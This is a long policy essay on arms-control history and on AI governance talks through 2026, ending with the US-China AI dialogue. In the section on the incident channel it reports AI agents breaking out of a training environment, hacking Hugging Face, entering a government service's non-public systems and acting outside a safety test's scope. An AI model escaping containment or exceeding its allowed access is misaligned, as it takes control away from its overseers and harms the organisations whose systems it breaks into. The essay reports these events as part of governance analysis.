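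So arguments probably helped Soviet leaders see strict limits as acceptable, and equality in missiles and the trade over offensive weapons made signing worthwhile. Each side could also value the treaty for its own reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that supporters of this treaty could see it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability or a way to gain an advantage.

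### How the missile defence treaty ended

Soviet behaviour in the 1980s suggests that the belief lasted. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a partly space-based shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet scientists recommended cheaper countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. The Soviet Union still broke the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and admitted the violation in 1989.

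Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, explains why experts could have so much influence in a closed system. Very few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but a leader who was convinced could impose a new policy. After 1989, scientists could speak more freely but had less success getting their policies adopted. The earlier period is encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade an authoritarian rival, although a policy that depends on a few people's beliefs can also end when those people are gone.

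The United States, the democratic side in this case, withdrew from the ABM treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty was a relic of the Cold War and that the country needed protection from states such as North Korea. In 2025, President Trump began a programme for a national missile shield, the Golden Dome, with interceptors in space, which the treaty had banned. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and none of the limits that the two countries agreed in 1972 remains in force.

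### What seismologists could settle

The two sides in the Cold War tried to get their experts to agree before they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. On 1 July 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side, met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could secretly break such a ban. According to Johan Holst, whom Adler cites, Western participants often expected to "convince the Easterners by logical argument". In seven weeks, the scientists agreed on a network of some 170 to 180 monitoring posts that could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Formal negotiations on a ban opened that October.

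The agreement soon weakened. In January 1959, the United States said new data from its underground tests showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American scientists then calculated that a bomb set off in a huge cavern might produce a much weaker signal. Soviet officials saw the new data as an excuse to reopen a settled question. Experts from both sides met again in late 1959 and quarrelled.

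Better science could reduce the number of suspicious tremors, but the governments still had to agree on how many inspections to allow. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists couldn't determine the right number, because it depended on how much risk of Soviet cheating the United States would accept and how much spying the Soviet Union would tolerate. In August 1963, the two countries and Britain avoided the problem by banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect.

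The 1963 treaty also served a political purpose. Cameron describes an unwritten understanding that West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The ban supported this understanding because a country that could not test in the open would find it harder to develop a bomb. The treaty is still in force in 2026, and the United States and Russia have not openly broken it.

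In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismic experts at Sweden's suggestion. Its members worked out how to exchange earthquake data and tried out a global network in 1984, 1991 and 1995, but they had no authority to discuss whether governments should ban underground nuclear tests. This narrow task let the group survive nearly two decades in which governments made little progress. When governments began to negotiate a complete ban in 1994, they had a tested design for monitoring it.

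In 1986, another group of scientists answered a more political question, whether the Soviet Union would allow foreign monitors near its test sites. The Reagan administration had long doubted that it would. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, and in May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences made an agreement with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. By July, American seismologists were setting up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

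The project showed that Moscow would accept monitors and gave seismologists useful data on how signals travel through the rock there. It did not change American policy. The Reagan administration said the country had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and the dispute over detection had partly hidden this more basic disagreement. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The United States stopped only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Congress had imposed a pause.

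The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, reports that the treaty's monitoring stations had detected North Korean tests and radioactivity from the Fukushima accident in Japan. The treaty has still not taken effect, because eight of the 44 countries whose ratification it needs have never ratified it and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. The US Senate rejected it in 1999.

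Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. In October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026, American officials accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020 and muffling the explosion. The monitoring organisation said it had detected no such test, but its network cannot reliably detect very small explosions. Governments can therefore still disagree about whether such explosions took place, more than sixty years after the first calculations about caverns.

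### China and the test ban

China gave up more than most countries when it signed the test ban in September 1996. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so it had less data for maintaining and improving its weapons without further testing. It had also insisted for years on an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as blasts to dig canals.

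Alastair Iain Johnston tests his ideas about persuasion and social influence on China. He chose China because it was new to most international institutions in 1980, so he could compare its behaviour before and after it joined. In *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001), he notes that many scholars neglect persuasion and social influence partly because changes in a government's interests are hard to observe.

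He attributes China's signature mainly to social influence. By June 1996, China was almost alone in demanding an exception for peaceful explosions, and it dropped the demand that month. Chinese officials said that most of the world wanted the ban and that a responsible major power could not be seen to block it. Many of them still regarded signing as a sacrifice. If they had been persuaded, more of them would probably have said that the treaty made China safer.

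Before turning to social explanations, Johnston looks for material ones in payments, threats and signs that the treaty was harmless to China, and finds none of them sufficient. Japan's attempt to penalise China supports him. It froze most of its grant aid to China in August 1995 because of Chinese nuclear tests, but China carried out two more in the summer of 1996. A more serious objection is that China may have hurried through the tests it needed and then given up little by signing. That would explain why it waited until July 1996 to stop, but not the concern with isolation. Officials may, however, find it more flattering to tell an interviewer about responsibility than to say that the test programme was finished.

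Bargaining affected the details of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China feared that other countries would use on-site inspections to spy on it. In August 1996, it agreed with the United States that an inspection would need the support of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. Social influence may explain why China stayed in the negotiations, but it does not explain why the threshold was set at 30 votes.

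Johnston finds better evidence of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, an annual security dialogue that began in 1994 among countries in Asia and the Pacific. Chinese officials at first suspected that other members would use it to gang up on China. By 1997, China was helping to run one of the forum's meetings, in Beijing, and officials who attended regularly were arguing at home that such talks could make China safer. The forum could not offer money or punish anyone. It worked by consensus, so the officials could listen without fearing a hostile vote.

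Only a small number of diplomats were involved, and participation required little of China because the forum did not deal with Taiwan or limit any Chinese weapon. As Foot points out in a review, Johnston writes about individuals and groups inside institutions, and about states only through them. The diplomats may have been persuaded while the army was not.

China signed the test ban but has not ratified it. After the US Senate rejected the treaty, China could wait without being the obvious obstacle, and the pressure that had led it to sign became much weaker. Its delay is what one would expect if it had signed out of concern about isolation. If China's government had been persuaded that the ban made the country safer, it would have had a reason to ratify without waiting for Washington.

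### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. After Russia admitted this in 1992, governments had strong evidence that a promise alone was not enough.

Governments began with experts on biological weapons, as they had on nuclear tests. In 1992 and 1993, government specialists assessed 21 ways of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and concluded that some combinations would be useful. Negotiations on a protocol started in 1995. By the spring of 2001, the chairman had produced a complete draft that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

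On 25 July 2001, the United States rejected the draft and said that no rewriting would fix it. American officials argued that it would not catch cheaters and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Other countries gave up on the protocol, and a conference that December broke off after the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate.

The American argument had some merit. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and a small laboratory gives off no signal like the tremor from a nuclear test. In an invented example, inspectors visit 100 of a country's 5,000 laboratories at random each year and have a 50% chance of recognising a weapons programme in a laboratory that has one. Their chance of finding a programme hidden in a single laboratory is then only 1% a year. Supporters replied that the visits were mainly meant to discourage false declarations, and that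 intelligence about a particular site could prompt an investigation. They also doubted that the United States wanted to protect only commercial secrets, especially after American newspapers revealed in September 2001 that it had run secret research on defence against biological weapons.

The arrival of a new American president that January helps to explain the timing, but American officials had also had doubts about the protocol under his predecessor. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The government became more worried about biological weapons but still rejected the protocol, so the obstacle was its view of the protocol as a remedy. Frontier AI raises a similar problem, because the same data centre can train a medical system or a dangerous one, and a visitor may not be able to tell which.

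From 2003, members of the biological weapons convention continued to meet regularly to discuss subjects such as laboratory safety, but they had no power to agree on binding rules. Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* uses Cold War talks on conventional weapons to explain why governments create weak institutions. They may do so to save face when they are under pressure to create an institution but still disagree about whether it is a good idea. The meetings on biological weapons fit this description fairly well.

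Nearly 190 countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2026, and none openly defends biological weapons. But the ban still has no inspectors. In September 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance, which would require governments to agree on who should control the AI and what evidence it should examine.

### The treaty without nuclear-armed states

Campaigners against nuclear weapons tried the humanitarian approach that had worked on landmines, by gathering evidence about what a nuclear explosion does to people. In 2010, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five nuclear powers that belong to it, expressed "deep concern" about the humanitarian consequences of using nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then held conferences in 2013 and 2014, where experts described burns, radiation, famine and the risk of accidents. They concluded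 that no country or aid organisation could cope with the immediate effects on survivors.

On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The nine states that have them stayed away from the negotiations, as did almost all of the countries that rely on American protection. The Netherlands, which attended because its parliament had insisted, cast the only vote against.

Between 2010 and 2017, the reframing led more governments to discuss nuclear weapons in humanitarian terms, and countries without nuclear weapons stopped waiting for the nuclear powers to agree. But most of the ban's supporters had already given up the right to nuclear weapons under earlier treaties, so the ban required few of them to change their policies. It provides little evidence that argument persuaded any state to give up a weapon.

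Nuclear-armed governments could accept the campaigners' evidence and still defend the weapons. They argued that everyone had always known how terrible the weapons were, and that this was why the weapons prevented war. The landmine campaigners could answer the military case with evidence from past wars, but nobody can test whether the great powers would have fought without nuclear weapons. International tension also rose after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and US allies became less willing to question American protection.

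The treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 members in 2026, none of them nuclear-armed. In January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Campaigners can quote this sentence whenever one of the five threatens to use nuclear weapons. It will be harder to use as an argument for giving up the weapons, because each of the five says it keeps them to prevent such a war.

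## What have international talks on AI changed so far?

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments met again in Seoul and Paris. In February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations, again including the United States and China, endorsed another declaration on AI, but it contained no such warning. In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the first United Nations forum on AI. Each host had a different view of the talks' purpose.

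| Meeting | Who accepted the text | Main promise | Wording on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and India | Study the risks together and develop national policies to match | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China did not sign | Try to define thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight |
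| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India; the United States and Britain declined | Widen access, and study AI's effects on jobs and energy | Praise for the earlier summits, without the warning of catastrophe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills, science and growth | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |
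| Geneva, July 2026 | Nobody, since there was no text to sign | None | Left to the co-chairs' summary |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain kept the first summit small and focused on frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration was strongly worded but did not require any government to test, report or limit anything. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release.

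The Seoul texts were the most specific of the series. Ministers named dangers that an expert could test for and aimed to propose risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit. Sixteen companies promised to publish, by the same date, the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

Rhetorical entrapment needs a clear promise, and these promises also had a deadline. The list of companies later grew to twenty, and about a dozen had published a safety framework by the spring of 2025. The governments reached Paris without agreed thresholds, and the Paris statement did not address them. It was easier to single out a company that had published nothing than any one of the 27 governments, because they had set a joint "ambition" that they could all miss together.

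At the Paris summit, France widened the agenda to jobs, energy, culture and investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI. J.D. Vance, the American vice president, told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, later described this as an attempt to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Britain gave a different reason for not signing the summit's statement, which its government said lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

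India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave most of the agenda to development. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that on the last scheduled day Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Meanwhile, according to Common Dreams, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was trying to "maximize the number" of countries endorsing the summit's declaration and hoped for more than 80. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States.

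In New Delhi, companies also made new voluntary promises to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages. These promises would be useful to a ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka, but they wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### The mandate and format of the Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Governments and others were to discuss international cooperation and share lessons, to help use AI for development and narrow digital divides. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) lists safe AI, human rights, transparency and open-source development among the topics. The dialogue covers only civilian uses. The United States did not block the resolution, but it opposed the UN's role during a Security Council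 debate the day before the dialogue's formal launch that September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

The organisers collected views for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa.

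Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. Other counts range from 2,200 to more than 4,200 participants.

After the scientific panel's presentation on the first morning, governments on a list of speakers began reading statements. Each country had three minutes, while heads of government and groups of countries had five. The microphones switched off automatically when time ran out. The delegate for the Group of 77 and China, the main alliance of developing countries, was partway through a sentence about her fourth and last priority when the chair thanked her, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

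The two main sessions for governments had three and a half hours between them, according to the timetable published by eTrade for all. That was enough for 70 three-minute statements without pauses, but all 163 delegations would have needed more than eight hours. There was no time for ministers to answer one another. There were also four thematic sessions, on opportunities, divides, safety and human rights, but anyone who wanted to speak in the first also had to sign up beforehand.

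The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned in January against "two days of scripted national statements". After the dialogue, three legal scholars complained in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". They argue that inclusive discussion needs at least some shared understanding of the problem, and they looked for one in the statements.

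States did not find common ground in human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the statements of the Group of 77, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. A Uruguayan diplomat read out the Group of 77 statement, so Uruguay evidently held a view that the group would not put in writing. A researcher who read only that statement would get Uruguay's position wrong.

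The three scholars also found little about a forum that could keep AI from threatening peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology and the ability to govern it. They think this focus could produce real commitments because it suits the UN's work on development.

Some speakers did raise severe risks. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for common baselines and evaluation methods for frontier systems. Georgia's president spoke of preventing existential risks. The prime minister of Eswatini said that AI systems must not decide their own growth path outside human authority, and that voluntary principles were not enough. These speakers were asking for quite strict rules, but Guterres has no power to impose them, and Georgia and Eswatini are small states that do not build frontier systems.

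Everyone in the talks could have appealed to the scientific panel's report as an outside authority. The Group of 77 did, but mainly to confirm concerns that developing countries had "consistently raised", such as the concentration of computing power in a few places. The report does support those concerns, but the panel also warned in it that safeguards are falling behind, and no procedure required governments to respond to the parts of the report they had not mentioned.

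A moderated panel of experts on the second day worked differently. The moderator asked the panellists questions, and they heard one another's answers. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a speaker who works with AI companies builds on a colleague's point about defining risk clearly to argue for separate risk profiles for each industry. The exchange was small, and nobody on the panel was negotiating for a government.

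### What the co-chairs recorded

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence".

1. AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
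2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, and children in particular need protection.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Safety was one of the four themes of the first United Nations Global Dialogue, but none of the four areas of convergence mentions testing frontier systems, limiting them or reporting accidents. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, a coalition of campaign groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The areas of convergence contain no such ban.

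The summary is also weak evidence of what governments think, because the co-chairs wrote it and no delegation had to accept it. The third area seems to overstate agreement, since some statements left out human rights.

Child protection is more plausibly real common ground. Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would test any system a child can access, and a member of the scientific panel described how an AI companion had reinforced a teenager's suicidal thoughts. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had called for similar safeguards in June. Ulbert and colleagues would expect this sort of argument to succeed, because it fits norms that nearly every government already accepts and rests on cases that people can examine. Governments would also have to do very little, since companies would do most of the work.

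*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among officials and experts two weeks after Geneva. Several called the dialogue a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found it "abstract and high-level". Both judgments seem fair. Estonia's ambassador had said at the opening that the aim was to understand differences rather than eliminate them, and participants can at least learn what the differences are from three-minute statements. Aneja and Gupta's objection is harder to answer. They say that researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the dialogue has no authority to turn talk into obligations.

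### The United States and Britain

The American position changed most, largely because of an election. President Biden's government signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul and set up an institute to test frontier models. Three weeks after President Trump took office, Vice President Vance refused to sign in Paris. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the new administration objected to "burdensome regulations" and to Chinese companies shaping standards for surveillance. But these were the views of different people, and nobody had persuaded Biden's government to change its position.

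The United States returned to signing in New Delhi, but its position had probably changed less than the text had. The declaration was built on voluntary cooperation and economic growth, and it contained little that an opponent of global governance had to refuse. India wanted as many signatories as possible, which gave reluctant governments influence over the wording.

In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the Trump administration remained "highly skeptical of supranational bodies". He said it was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, but had not decided. A day later, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The statement and the order suggest that officials had become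 more worried about what the models could do. They could have learned about these capabilities from American companies and security agencies, and there is no sign that a foreign delegate persuaded them.

The United States kept a low profile in Geneva. Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent or peripheral, but Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative spoke about the need for an independent scientific baseline and the danger of a race to the bottom.

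Britain also changed governments, in July 2024, but its new Labour government had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. It refused to sign in Paris, saying the text was too weak. That reason was consistent with its promise, as signing would have been. A few days later, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The New Delhi declaration casts some doubt on that explanation, because Britain signed it even though it was no stronger on severe risks than the Paris statement. At all four summits, Britain made the same decision as the United States on whether to sign. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain this more simply than a separate judgment of each text. British officials denied following the American lead in Paris, and four decisions are too few to prove them wrong.

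### India, El Salvador and Zambia

India signed at every summit, but its priorities hardly changed. It wanted AI for farmers, clinics and schools, and a place among the countries that make the rules. It briefly took a stricter approach at home on 1 March 2024, when its technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models in India. Start-up founders and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Industry therefore seems to have influenced India's position more directly than any summit did. By 2026, the summits focused on what India had wanted from the start, a change India had helped bring about as co-chair in Paris and then as host.

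El Salvador and Zambia did not sign the Bletchley Declaration, whose only African signatories were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The two countries' records are shorter, but they show what newcomers want from the talks.

El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue shortly after it joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and minerals. El Salvador also signed a statement on AI opportunity with the United States and 33 others. Its vice president, Félix Ulloa, mentioned both in Geneva and presented rules and growth as parts of one policy, telling delegates that smart regulation and strong institutions attract investment. A small state can evidently take part in the UN process and an American-led group at the same time.

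Zambia's ambassador spoke in Geneva for a group of countries that wants capacity-building at the centre of the dialogue. The group affirmed every country's right to choose its own path in AI, criticised unilateral economic measures, and asked countries to share risk-assessment tools and safety-test data. This last request links capacity-building to safety, because a country needs computing power and trained people before it can test AI systems.

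### The vote in November

By late November, the consensus of August 2025 had broken down. Russia proposed a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and development. A committee of the General Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so fewer than half of the participating countries voted for it. The full Assembly must also approve the draft before it becomes a resolution.

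According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it would influence a separate UN review before governments had properly discussed the subject. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote itself proved the lack of consensus. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates. Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, quotes a Russian diplomat as saying that the supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from certain states and corporations.

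Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second dialogue. It was asking for much less than India and China did in the ozone talks, but it also had much less bargaining power.

The reported reasons these governments gave concern procedure, fairness between technologies, and money, so the vote is weak evidence of how dangerous any of them thinks AI is. Some Western governments may also have been voting against Russia as much as against its text.

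### Dilution, or the price of broad consent?

One can read the talks as a dilution of governments' early concern about AI risk. In 2023, governments warned of catastrophe, and in 2024 they tried to define where severe risk begins. By 2026, they were endorsing AI that is trustworthy and good for growth. Aneja and Gupta object to the order of the themes in Geneva, where opportunities and access came before safety and human rights. They also question the underlying assumption that more AI is good for a country and having less is simply a deficit to overcome. They argue that this framing turns attention away from the companies and governments responsible for AI's harms.

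More than 140 UN members had no part in the Bletchley declaration, even if every EU member is counted as having joined it. On the more favourable reading, talks that also offer these countries training and computing power give them a reason to attend and some means of applying whatever the others agree. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes a tension built into the UN, whose legitimacy depends on including everybody, even though this makes it hard to agree on more than every member will accept.

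The texts fit the first reading better. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia all accepted the word "catastrophic" in the 2023 Bletchley text, so dropping it was not necessary to win their support. The United States and Britain also did not sign the broader Paris text. But the Bletchley wording was not binding, and a government that will sign a warning may still want something in return for taking on an obligation.

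In the ozone talks, richer countries paid poorer ones to accept specific limits on certain chemicals. At the AI summits, governments have added access, skills and investment to the agenda without asking for a safety commitment in return. Broadening the agenda to win wide consent may turn out to be worthwhile if a later agreement makes that exchange, for instance by giving countries computing power and training on condition that they report serious accidents.

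The number of signatories is a poor measure of progress when two countries dominate the technology. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report.

### What is planned for 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second UN dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The scientific panel will have published another report by then, and governments will be reviewing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the panel and the dialogue.

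The new co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings, which is more ambitious than recording where views converge. They will again have only two days, so most of the discussion would have to happen in the months before. Campaign groups have asked for speakers to be confirmed at least two weeks ahead, and for a way to submit their views if they cannot speak.

The scientific panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the dialogue, in New York. The Assembly would have to agree to a third, and it has just split over a resolution about the UN's role.

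## What can the United States and China settle by argument?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier in California. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments published separate accounts and announced neither a joint statement nor a second meeting.

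Biden and Xi got a little further in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In their readouts (official summaries of the meeting), both governments affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly invited China and Russia to match it. China probably gave up very little, since there is no sign that its generals wanted to hand the decision to a machine. But both governments published nearly the same sentence, so either can quote it to the other.

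### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. He visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither side gave a date or a format.

The United States and China discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of their trade talks. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. They also discussed other topics, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent said the United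 States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work.

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then confirmed they would set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November.

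On 10 November, Bessent told a gala in New York that the dialogue had begun. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later the governments had not published a date for the November round, and by early December there was no public report that it had taken place.

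Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout, published in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no such commitment. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

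| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Checks on advanced systems before release | Expected on the agenda | Not listed |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Only a general call for human control of AI |
| Rules for the rest of the world | Opposed to global regulation | The UN should be the main channel |

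The military undertaking is therefore weaker than the nuclear one of 2024, although it covers more. If China put an autonomous weapon into service, an American diplomat could quote only Bessent's description of what Xi had agreed to. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the undertaking will work. The word "involved" is also unclear, because it covers both an officer who approves each target and one who switches on a system that then chooses a hundred targets by itself.

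### What the incident channel leaves open

Nobody outside the two governments knows who would answer a message sent through the channel, which incidents would justify using it, or what the receiving government should do next. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack (cited in EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

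The incidents of summer 2026 show how hard it will be to set the threshold. In June, a model from the American company OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Models from Anthropic, another American developer, compromised three other organisations. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

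If the channel covered only threats to the other country's national security, Washington might not have had to report any of its own cases to Beijing. If it covered every AI system that breaks into a computer outside its test environment, both governments would have used it several times in one summer. The broader rule would give officials more practice, but companies would have to report such break-ins to their governments promptly. Lim and Kok note that the private sector has no part in the plan so far.

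A warning also has to be believable. Suppose Arden finds an AI agent from Belmar inside its electricity network, and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Belmar sends a message saying it was an accident. Every government whose system had escaped would send that message, but say 60% of attackers would too, since it might delay retaliation. The message therefore raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 63%. Now suppose Belmar also hands over the means to shut the agent down, and that 80% of honest governments would do both, but only 5% of attackers. The probability of an accident is then 94%. A telephone line between the two governments is therefore useful mainly if the caller can also send something an attacker would want to keep.

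Calls on earlier hotlines have also gone unanswered. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China may have stayed silent on purpose, to show anger or to gain time, in which case better equipment would not have helped.

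### What moved the two governments

The American position changed more than the Chinese one. Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control was already in the AI governance proposal that China published in October 2023. The United States went from having no AI talks with China to proposing a joint alert system. In Shenzhen, however, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

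AI-enabled hacking best explains what the two governments chose to discuss. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with cyberattack abilities that no earlier system had shown. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model raised high-level concern in both countries. The next month, Trump and Xi agreed to talk. The July break-ins came too late to explain that agreement, but they could explain the American proposal in September, which was about incidents of this kind.

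Public argument inside the United States pushed in the same direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September, and according to the German Marshall Fund, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump refused, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An alert channel let his administration respond to the alarm without slowing any American company. Public opinion in China is much harder to observe, and little evidence shows whether it affected Xi.

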